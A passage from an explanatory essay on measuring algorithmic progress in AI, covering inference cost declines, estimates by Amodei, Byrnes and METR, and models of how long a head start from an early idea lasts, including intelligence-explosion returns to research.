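| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |

The remaining fall is about 3-fold a year, which the paper attributes to algorithmic progress. SWE-bench Verified had too few open models for the same calculation. Even with all the best-value models, its 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so prices there may not have fallen.

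The factor of 1.43 seems to come from a misreading. The researchers assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but according to the title of their source, an Epoch AI analysis by Robi Rahman, performance per dollar rises by 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give about 3.6. Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% would give 3.1, so the conclusion hardly changes.

The choice of models matters much more. With all open models included instead of only the best-value ones, the adjusted cost fell 1.9-fold a year on the mock AIME. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year before the adjustment. That is less than the assumed gain from hardware, so the adjusted figure was 0.85, which shows no sign of algorithmic progress. The researchers suggest that many developers were aiming for speed or for skills that these benchmarks don't test. The rate of decline also depends on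 the score, as it does for training compute. Before any adjustment, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

The paper compares its result with a study by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency after allowing for better hardware. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

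### Why running costs are a different measure

The 3-fold rate measures how much cheaper it has become to run a model that reaches a given score, not how much less compute it takes to train one. The paper counts better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as algorithmic progress. Prices also depend on how fully a seller uses its chips, which has no effect on the number of operations.

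A developer could also lower its prices without a new idea by training a smaller model for longer, like the half-size model in the earlier scaling-law example.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that distillation explains most of the 3-fold rate. Developers train small models on the outputs of the largest ones, so as the largest models improve, small models can reach scores that used to require a bigger model. A reader objected that inventing distillation brings a single large gain, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones.

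Byrnes replied with an example in which one developer distils an older Claude model into a 100-billion-parameter model, and another distils a newer Claude model into a 40-billion-parameter one. The two models might get the same scores, because the better teacher makes up for the second model's smaller size, but the second would cost much less to run. The reader agreed that distilling better teachers into models of a fixed size would keep bringing gains.

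If Byrnes is right, part of the 3-fold rate comes from the compute used for larger teacher models. Multiplying that rate by the growth in training compute would then count some of that compute twice.

*The Price of Progress* also estimates how much progress came from spending more on running models. Among the best-value models, the log-odds of the GPQA-Diamond score rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 with the cost of running the benchmark held constant, so about half of the improvement was associated with higher spending. Holding cost constant reduced the yearly rise by less on the mock AIME (from 2.6 to 2.2) and SWE-bench Verified (from 1.1 to 0.89). It made no difference among the seven models that set GPQA-Diamond records, though that is a very small sample.

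Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) gives a faster and more recent rate, with the cost of reaching a given score falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year.

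The 13-fold figure includes everything that makes a model cheaper for the buyer, so it is not a rate of algorithmic progress. Dividing it by 1.49 to account for better chips would leave about 8.7-fold, but that would still include the effects of lower profit margins, fuller use of the chips and distillation.

### Amodei's guess of four times a year

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a rate for training in a 2025 essay that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes. He uses "compute multiplier" to mean the factor by which an innovation reduces the cost of a given result. For example, a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. According to Amodei, every leading company regularly finds multipliers of around 1.2, sometimes finds ones of around 2, and occasionally finds ones of around 10.

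Amodei starts from a rate of 1.68-fold a year, from a paper his team published in 2020. This matches Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, since 2^(12/16) is 1.68. Amodei writes that progress has probably sped up a great deal since then, and that the older figure doesn't account for "efficiency and hardware". He guesses that the rate is now "maybe ~4x/year".

It is unclear exactly what the fourfold figure covers. Amodei's examples include changes to a model's design and better ways of running it on existing hardware, and he notes that new hardware has the same effect on cost. If the figure includes all of the 49% yearly gain from cheaper chips, about 2.7-fold a year remains, close to the eight-month estimate. If it includes none of that gain, algorithms are improving considerably faster than that estimate implies. The figure probably excludes reinforcement learning, which Amodei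 discusses separately.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, has also given an informal figure of 3-fold a year, without explanation. Anthropic's researchers know the results of far more large experiments than outsiders do, so these guesses deserve some weight. But they come without the data or a precise definition, so they can't settle a disagreement between published estimates.

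### Adding up the known improvements

Byrnes was struck by how closely three of these figures agree, and argues that the agreement is a coincidence because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Halving time | What becomes cheaper | What else the figure includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months | Training to a given loss, in operations | Some gains from better data |
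| Amodei | 4-fold | 6 months | Training to a given result, in dollars | Better use of chips, and perhaps better chips |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 7.6 months | Running a model with a given score, in dollars | Distillation, better data and better use of chips |

Byrnes went through the known improvements one by one to see what training gains are plausible. The first group is changes to the learning algorithm. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law, Byrnes allows a factor of 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for methods they didn't test. Together these make less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

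The second group is methods that let models read longer texts, and the third is better data. Byrnes considers both important but found no reliable way to quantify either.

Another group, which Byrnes calls optimizations, fits the training program to particular chips. Optimizing a crude early program might make training 20 times faster, and perhaps 3 times faster if engineers have already made the easy improvements. These gains can't continue as a steady exponential, because each chip can only do so many operations per second.

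Byrnes puts reinforcement learning and reasoning in a separate category of changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency. A reader objected that this training does save compute, because it lets a small model match a larger one trained without it. The reader has a good case, since Davidson and colleagues and Epoch AI's study of reasoning models both calculated such savings. Leaving them out makes the total gain look smaller than benchmark-based estimates suggest.

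Byrnes then compares this list with Amodei's guess of a 4-fold improvement a year. Amodei has worked mainly on transformer-based language models for at least seven years, which at that rate would give an improvement of about 16,000-fold, far more than the list can explain. Readers pointed out that Amodei was guessing the current rate, not an average. Byrnes accepts that the rate may once have been lower but still thinks that Amodei's description implies a total of at least 3,000-fold.

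That minimum seems too high. If the yearly factor had grown steadily from 1.68 to 4 over the seven years, the total would be about 800-fold. Byrnes allows 10-fold for changes to the learning algorithm, so better data, longer contexts and better use of chips would still have to account for a factor of about 80, rather than 300 or more.

Byrnes suspects that some of the difference comes from double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity during training. It buys more chips, and because they have to exchange more data, the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back up to 60%, which the company might record as a compute multiplier of 1.5. An outsider would see only that the company has more chips and uses them as fully as before. Multiplying the company's 1.5 by the outsider's estimate of compute growth would count the same gain twice.

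The same thing can happen with new chips that do low-precision arithmetic faster. If engineers adapt the training method to use this arithmetic, the company may attribute the gain to better algorithms when outsiders have already attributed it to better hardware.

Some readers thought the numbers were wrong. The first version of the essay gave a figure of up to 20-fold for system optimizations, and one reader replied that the true figure was about 2-fold. The reader compared the share of their chips' capacity that large training runs had actually used:

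| Model or system | Year | Share of capacity used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 38% to 43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 39% |

The highest figure is only 1.8 times the lowest, and the figures show no clear upward trend. In the revised essay, Byrnes accepts these numbers and explains that the two factors measure different things. Engineers may be able to make a crude program 20 times faster on a fixed set of chips, while the share of capacity used barely rises over the years because each larger set of chips brings new communication problems. Neither factor affects estimates that count operations, such as the one by Ho and colleagues.

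The same reader thought that the essay underestimated changes to the learning algorithm, because Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six of more than 40 innovations. One of the others, an optimizer called Muon, may give a 2-fold gain by itself. One of the paper's authors replied that it covers methods only up to 2023, to match the period that Ho and colleagues studied, so it leaves out several of these methods. Byrnes's revised list includes a factor of 2 for such methods, and that factor could easily be too low.

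The reader also gave an example of a roughly 10-fold gain that didn't involve distillation or text aimed at the test. DeepMind's Gopher, trained in 2021, matched the scores of two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that data could explain this, since Gopher's training collection included about 20 times more text from books. The comparison doesn't establish whether data explains the gap, but it shows how much developers can differ in efficiency, since the older model was more efficient.

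### What METR saw inside Anthropic

A company's internal records could settle many of these arguments. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on pre-training, reinforcement learning, training compute and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

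METR estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

The published evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the company's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

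When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

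Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points that would help separate the effects of algorithms and compute.

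### Why a faster trend doesn't give the split

Even if models are improving twice as fast, this doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from algorithms. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues in terms of effective compute that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must provide all of the extra progress, so algorithmic progress must be more than twice as fast as before. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that it is about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

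How much algorithmic progress sped up depends on how much algorithms contributed before. Let c and a be the earlier yearly growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, in powers of ten. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, the new growth in efficiency is 2(c + a) − c, or c + 2a. Algorithmic progress therefore speeds up by a factor of 2 + c/a. Cotra's range implies that algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth.

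With training compute growing 5-fold a year throughout, different earlier rates of algorithmic progress lead to very different results:

| Earlier algorithmic progress | Speed-up needed | New algorithmic progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8-fold a year | 3.6 times | 39-fold a year |
| 6-fold a year | 2.9 times | 180-fold a year |
| 10-fold a year | 2.7 times | 500-fold a year |

All three rows fit the same doubling in capability. These rates are so high partly because the calculation assumes that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Reinforcement learning aimed at benchmark tasks may also have inflated the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which suit that kind of training.

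The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. In a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by about as much, but not until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement doubled only once, so Anthropic's acceleration may simply reflect large-scale reasoning training that began a year later than OpenAI's.

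That would still be algorithmic progress, but it would come from one important method, not from AI speeding up research generally. Data from unreleased models help only a little in distinguishing these explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, but that the internal models rule this out. The internal models don't rule out a lasting change of pace caused by reinforcement learning. METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI might rule that out, but Anthropic redacted them.

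Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different problem. Researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI helps them to produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

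In this model, quadrupling labour alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and research compute makes it four times as fast. After allowing for a likely increase in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

Research compute complicates the split between algorithms and compute. It isn't included in the final model's training compute, so every method described so far counts improvements found with research compute as algorithmic progress, even when finding them took thousands of expensive experiments.

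## How long a head start lasts when compute follows its own schedule

A halving time describes how fast methods improve overall. It doesn't show the effect of finding one method earlier than anyone otherwise would have. That head start might raise capability permanently, or only until others would have found the same method.

None of the studies directly calculates how long a head start lasts, so this section derives it by combining their growth rates and equations. The derivation starts by assuming a fixed compute schedule, in which chips, power and budgets determine how much compute is available and the new idea can't change that amount.

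### One idea, six months early

Suppose someone finds a method six months before anyone else would have, and it gives a compute-equivalent gain of 3 at every scale. Developers can use it immediately. Training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and all other methods together improve 2.83-fold a year, equivalent to the eight-month halving time. Effective compute therefore grows 11.6-fold a year without the new method.

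Once developers adopt the idea, effective compute is three times what it would have been. Ordinary progress would take

ln 3 / ln 11.6 = 0.45 years

to produce the same increase, so the idea puts AI about 5.4 months ahead. In month six others find it too, and from then on the world with the early idea has exactly the same methods and compute as the world without it. The table shows when each world reaches several levels of effective compute, starting from 1:

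| Effective compute | With the early idea | Without it | Time gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 | 0.3 months | 5.7 months | 5.4 months |
| 5 | 2.5 months | 6.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 10 | 5.9 months | 6.0 months | 0.1 months |
| 20 | 9.3 months | 9.3 months | none |

Only levels that AI would have reached within about six months arrive sooner.

The same idea is worth fewer months of progress when everything else improves faster. If compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 10-fold, the best guess of Epoch AI's Anson Ho, the idea is worth 3.4 months. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving 2.83-fold a year, it would be worth 12.7 months. Even then, no level would arrive more than six months early, because the idea reaches the other world in month six.

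The calculation also assumes that developers can use an idea as soon as they have it. If they start a large training run every four months, ideas found in months 1 and 7 enter training in months 4 and 8, so a six-month lead shrinks to four.

In practice, the hardest thing to estimate is when others would have found the idea. People have disagreed about this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and helped make ChatGPT possible. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, said in the discussion of his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that someone else would probably have used it. A commenter replied that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano called replaceability "a huge correction term" and suggested asking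 how much earlier investment had happened because of the work.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects the claim that advancing capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same work, arguing that the downsides are much greater than they may appear. The simple calculation does leave out any further discoveries that the early idea makes possible.

### When ideas build on ideas

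Economists have a standard equation for research that builds on earlier research, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × E^l.

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent l is usually below 1, because researchers who run twice as many experiments at once duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b, which is unrelated to the b in the scaling law, describes how much harder ideas become to find. If b is 0, the same experiments raise efficiency by the same percentage however advanced the methods already are. If b is above 0, each further percentage gain takes more experiments than the last.

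To see what happens to a lead, multiply both sides by b × A^(b−1). The left side becomes the rate of change of A^b, and A disappears from the right side:

d(A^b)/dt = b × k × E^l.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, integrates the same law and finds that A^b grows with cumulative research. Now compare a world that gets an early gain in efficiency with one that doesn't. Both have the same compute schedule, so research adds the same amount to A^b in each. The gap in A^b stays fixed while A^b itself keeps growing, so the gap matters less and less. For a small proportional lead x,

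x_t = x₀ × (A₀/A_t)^b.

The lead fades when b is above 0, but when b is 0, the equation describes pure percentage growth and a 10% lead stays at 10%.

The lead halves each time A grows by a factor of 2^(1/b), which takes T/b months if efficiency doubles every T months. If b = 0.5 and efficiency grows 2.83-fold a year, T is 8 months and the lead halves every 16 months.

A threefold lead is too large for this approximation. The exact ratio of the two efficiencies is

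[1 + (3^b − 1) × (A₀/A_t)^b]^(1/b).

The table shows how much of the threefold lead is left over time, and in brackets how many months of progress in effective compute it represents, with compute still growing 4.1-fold a year:

| b | After one year | After two years | After four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 (5.4 months) | 3.0 (5.4 months) | 3.0 (5.4 months) |
| 0.25 | 2.4 (4.3 months) | 2.0 (3.4 months) | 1.5 (2.1 months) |
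| 0.5 | 2.1 (3.5 months) | 1.6 (2.3 months) | 1.2 (0.9 months) |
| 1 | 1.7 (2.6 months) | 1.25 (1.1 months) | 1.03 (0.2 months) |

These leads last longer than the six months in the earlier calculation because the two calculations make different assumptions about the researchers who would have found the idea. In the earlier one, the world without the head start gets the idea in month six in addition to all its other progress, so both worlds then have the same methods. In Jones's equation, ideas don't arrive on fixed dates. When one arrives early, the researchers who would have found it work on something else. If b is 0, they find something equally valuable and the lead lasts. If b is above 0, the remaining ideas are harder to find, and the world without the head start gradually catches up.

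Under the equation, a lead is therefore permanent only if there are always more ideas as good as the one that came early. If that idea were also found independently in month six, the lead would disappear for any b of zero or more.

Old algorithms may also become less useful. Algorithms that suit GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, according to a footnote in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A lead based on such an algorithm would fade even if b were 0.

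### What steady progress implies about b

Nobody has measured b or l directly for AI research, but past growth gives some information about them. The yearly growth rate of A is proportional to E^l/A^b. If that rate is steady while experiment compute grows, A^b must grow as fast as E^l. Whitfill and colleagues write this as

g_A = (l/b) × g_E,

where g_A and g_E are the growth rates of the natural logarithms of A and E.

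This also lets us calculate the half-life of a lead without knowing b. A small lead fades at the rate b × g_A, which equals l × g_E, so its half-life is the doubling time of experiment compute divided by l. If experiment compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as training compute did, it doubles every 5.9 months. The half-life is then about six months if l is 1 and about a year if l is 0.5. The 16-month half-life in the example implies an l of about 0.37, meaning that doubling the experiments makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues similarly estimate that algorithmic growth returns to its steady rate with a half-life on the order of months.

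A b of zero fits the historical record poorly. With b = 0 and l = 0.5, growing experiment compute would make algorithmic progress speed up every year. An initial efficiency improvement of 2.83-fold a year would rise to about 8-fold a year after one year and about 70-fold a year after two. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration between 2012 and 2023. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't necessarily imply a low b, because METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

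*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that ideas have become harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed more and more research. AI is unlikely to be a complete exception.

In this model, the long-run rate of algorithmic progress depends on how fast experiment compute grows, so an early idea doesn't change it. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projections of its compute, which show growth slowing after about 2028. They forecast that AI able to complete month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continued. That four-year delay is far longer than the few months gained from the early idea.

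The main model treats experiment compute as the only input to research. Adding human researchers as a second input doesn't change how a lead fades, as long as their number also follows its own schedule. The result changes if better algorithms increase the amount of research.

### When AI does the research

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If an algorithmic advance halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, represents this by setting research labour equal to C × A, where C is the compute available for running AI researchers. Putting this in place of E gives

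dA/dt = k × C^l × A^(1+l−b).

With C fixed, the speed of progress depends only on the level of A, and the date makes no difference. Ord calculates the time it takes to climb from one level to another by adding up the time for each small step:

time = ∫ dA / f(A),

where f(A) is the speed of progress at level A. An early gain lets the world skip part of this climb. After that, it passes through the same levels at the same speeds as the other world, but always earlier by the time it skipped. The lead in time never fades, whatever the values of l and b.

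The lead in level behaves differently. A small proportional lead changes as

x_t = x₀ × (A_t/A₀)^(l−b).

If l exceeds b, progress speeds up as AI improves, so being the same number of months ahead means a larger and larger difference in efficiency. If l is below b, progress slows down and the difference shrinks. The next table starts from a growth rate of 2.83-fold a year:

| l − b | Lead in time from a threefold gain | Size of a 1% lead after efficiency grows 16-fold |
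| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 16.9 months | 0.25% |
| 0 | 12.7 months | 1% |
| 0.5 | 9.8 months | 4% |

The leads are longer than 5.4 months because compute no longer contributes to growth, so a threefold gain equals more months of ordinary progress.

These leads again assume that nobody in the other world finds the same gain independently. Suppose someone does in month six. If l equals b, the two worlds then become identical. But if l exceeds b by 0.5, about 2.5 months of the lead remain permanently, because AI in the leading world has been doing research faster for half a year and has made other discoveries.

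The lead in time stays fixed only if no outside factor drives progress. If l still exceeds b but new chips also keep arriving on their own schedule, the lead in level grows as before, but progress speeds up even more, so the lead in time shrinks. It shrinks in proportion to (C₀/C_t)^l, or roughly by half each year if compute grows 4.1-fold a year and l is 0.5.

A lead in level would also end if physical and practical limits put a ceiling on efficiency. The world with the early idea would reach the ceiling first, and the other world would catch up when it got there too. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts that ceiling 6 to 16 powers of ten above the efficiency at which AI first fully automates AI research. Reaching it from that point would take 13 to 35 years at 2.83-fold a year, though AI that accelerated its own development would get there much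 sooner.

Ord's main concern is that each cycle of the feedback loop takes time because developers have to design and train a new model. Efficiency therefore rises in steps that may last months or years. When l exceeds b, the smooth equation predicts that efficiency will reach infinity at a finite date. If the steps can't become arbitrarily short, that can't happen, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

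### Does l exceed b?

The ratio l/b, the returns to software research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI supplies all the research effort and the number of chips and people stays fixed, progress speeds up when the ratio is above 1, and a lead in level grows. When the ratio is below 1, progress slows and the lead shrinks.

The usual way to estimate the ratio follows from the steady-growth equation: divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli compares a new estimate with four earlier studies, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill:

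| Study | Basis | Returns | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
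| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the ranges include values above and below 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also finds the evidence inconclusive, but it says returns could plausibly be high enough for runaway growth and recommends preparing for that possibility.

These estimates vary with the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Tadepalli measures research effort by staff numbers at leading companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Combined with that growth rate, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 2.1-fold yearly gain in efficiency gives returns of 0.86. The eight-month halving time gives 1.2, and Ho's best guess of a 10-fold yearly gain gives 2.7. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could sustain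 its own acceleration, more than all the other inputs combined.

The estimate also depends on how research effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make another estimate that includes compute. They use annual growth of 3.7-fold for research compute, 2.3-fold for staff and 3-fold for efficiency. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third produces returns of about 0.95. Whitfill and colleagues quote the same 0.95 but give staff the two-thirds. Those weights would produce 1.1 from the same growth rates, so the choice of weights moves the estimate across the threshold of 1.

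If AI can replace researchers but not experiments, returns are much lower. When compute is fixed and has two-thirds of the weight, better AI increases only the labour input, which has the other third, so returns of 0.95 fall to about 0.3. A lead in level would then fade even if AI did all the work of human researchers. It is still unclear how far extra labour can make up for missing experiments, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the main attempt to measure this as inconclusive.

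Tadepalli adds the condition that the share of research tasks AI can do must grow quickly enough, because running more copies of an AI doesn't help with tasks it can't do at all. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development.

AI currently does only part of the research, so research now falls somewhere between a fixed schedule and full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes returns of about 1, in which case acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index increased the amount of research done by 15%. The paper's rough estimate of the actual increase is 9%. That estimate is based on Anthropic engineers' own reports that AI had made them four times as productive, a figure the paper describes as very likely too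 high.

In the paper's calculation, that 9% means that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases research effort by nearly 0.6%. If l and b are both 0.5 and efficiency still grows 2.83-fold a year, this effect raises the half-life of a small lead from 16 months to about three years. AI's help with research may therefore already be making head starts last longer. Since 9% is probably too high, three years is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate for those values of l and b.

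### Why the total flow of ideas doesn't settle the question

It is tempting to infer from fast algorithmic progress that each idea must have a lasting effect. But the same halving time is compatible with very different half-lives for a lead:

| b | l | Halving time of compute needed | Half-life of a small lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 8 months | 32 months |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 8 months | 16 months |
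| 1 | 0.74 | 8 months | 8 months |

All three rows have experiment compute growing 4.1-fold a year on its own schedule, and an observer who saw only the past trend couldn't tell the rows apart. For a given b, faster progress makes a lead fade sooner, because the lead's half-life is the halving time divided by b. With b at 0.5, shortening the halving time from eight months to four would cut the half-life from 16 months to 8.

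The Shapley share for algorithms doesn't measure how long a head start will last. A large share could consist entirely of ideas that rivals would have found a month later, while a small share could include one that nobody else would have found for years.

To learn how long leads last, researchers would have to see what happened after an unexpected change in when an idea arrived or how much research was done. For example, if a company's experiment budget suddenly doubled for reasons unrelated to the quality of its methods, the initial jump in its rate of progress would help to estimate l, and the speed at which that rate then fell back would help to estimate b. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes randomly assigning different amounts of labour and compute to research teams, which would provide some of this evidence, but notes that this would be expensive.

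### When an idea changes the compute schedule

Finding an idea early can also help a company get compute sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. The effect could begin before the revenue arrives, because AI companies' budgets depend largely on what investors expect. The company keeps any extra chips it has bought after its rivals find the same idea.

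In the RLHF discussion, the commenter roughly estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano guessed that increasing total investment by 2% to 5% would bring artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) one or two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if the increase lasted only one year.

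The commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks. One reason was that this money would go more directly towards building general AI than most AI investment does. Another was a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

Neither figure comes from a fitted model, and both include effects other than more compute. They also concern a product launch that attracted enormous attention, so an ordinary efficiency gain would probably change investment much less. Such a gain could matter more if companies lacked the money to buy available chips, and less if chips or electricity were scarce.

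## Whether ideas can be found and used before the compute for them exists

The head-start calculations so far assumed that developers can use a new idea immediately and that the idea saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. But some ideas take large experiments to discover, and others help little until training runs are larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats these as separate bottlenecks. A shortage of compute for experiments slows the search for better algorithms, while a shortage of training compute limits what developers can do with those algorithms.

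### A transformer in 2012

Suppose someone had invented the transformer in 2012, five years early. Gundlach and colleagues put its gain over the LSTM at 77-fold with the compute of 2017 and, for a transformer with a good balance of parameters and text, about 1,300-fold with the compute of 2023. Drawing a power law through these two points and following their trend line for compute, which rises 4.1-fold a year, gives a rough value for other years:

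| Year | Training compute on the trend line (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 2015 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 30 |
| 2017 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 77 |
| 2020 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 320 |
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | 1,300 |

The 2012 figure is the best supported, because it is close to the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models. The later figures depend on the extrapolation. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, their estimate of the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold.

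A sevenfold gain would not have produced a useful chatbot in 2012. According to the fitted curves, a transformer trained with 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP would have a perplexity of about 165 on web text, compared with about 15 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

Having the transformer in 2012 instead of 2017 would also bring progress forward by less than five years. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year in both scenarios and nothing else improves, the early transformer gives the same gain in 2012 as about 17 months of growth in compute. Its advantage then widens until 2017, when the scenario without it gets the transformer too and catches up at once. No level of performance arrives more than about 2.3 years early. The lead would be shorter still if other methods were also improving.

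The early gain might have been smaller than sevenfold, because the experiments trained both designs with AdamW, an optimizer that appeared in late 2017. Gundlach and colleagues found transformers notably less stable when they trained them with SGD, an older optimizer.

### What it took to find past innovations

The trend line shows how much compute researchers typically used in 2012, not how much they could have bought. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight graphics processors. At full speed, that machine could do the work in five and a half days. If the compute a dollar buys grew 30% a year, the rate Barnett cites, a machine of the same price in 2012 would have needed about 20 days.

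So a shortage of chips probably didn't prevent an earlier discovery. A team that spent as much in 2012 as Google did in 2017 could have trained a model with about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a scale at which the gain over an LSTM would have been around 100-fold. The gain in the hypothetical is small only if researchers keep to the compute schedule despite having a reason to spend more.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that developers used in two well-documented open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The compute for each is the total used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, which was available for 23 of the 36. These are some of the entries:

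| Innovation | Year | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Chip speed (trillion operations a second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training data structures over many chips | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | unknown |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
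| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | unknown |

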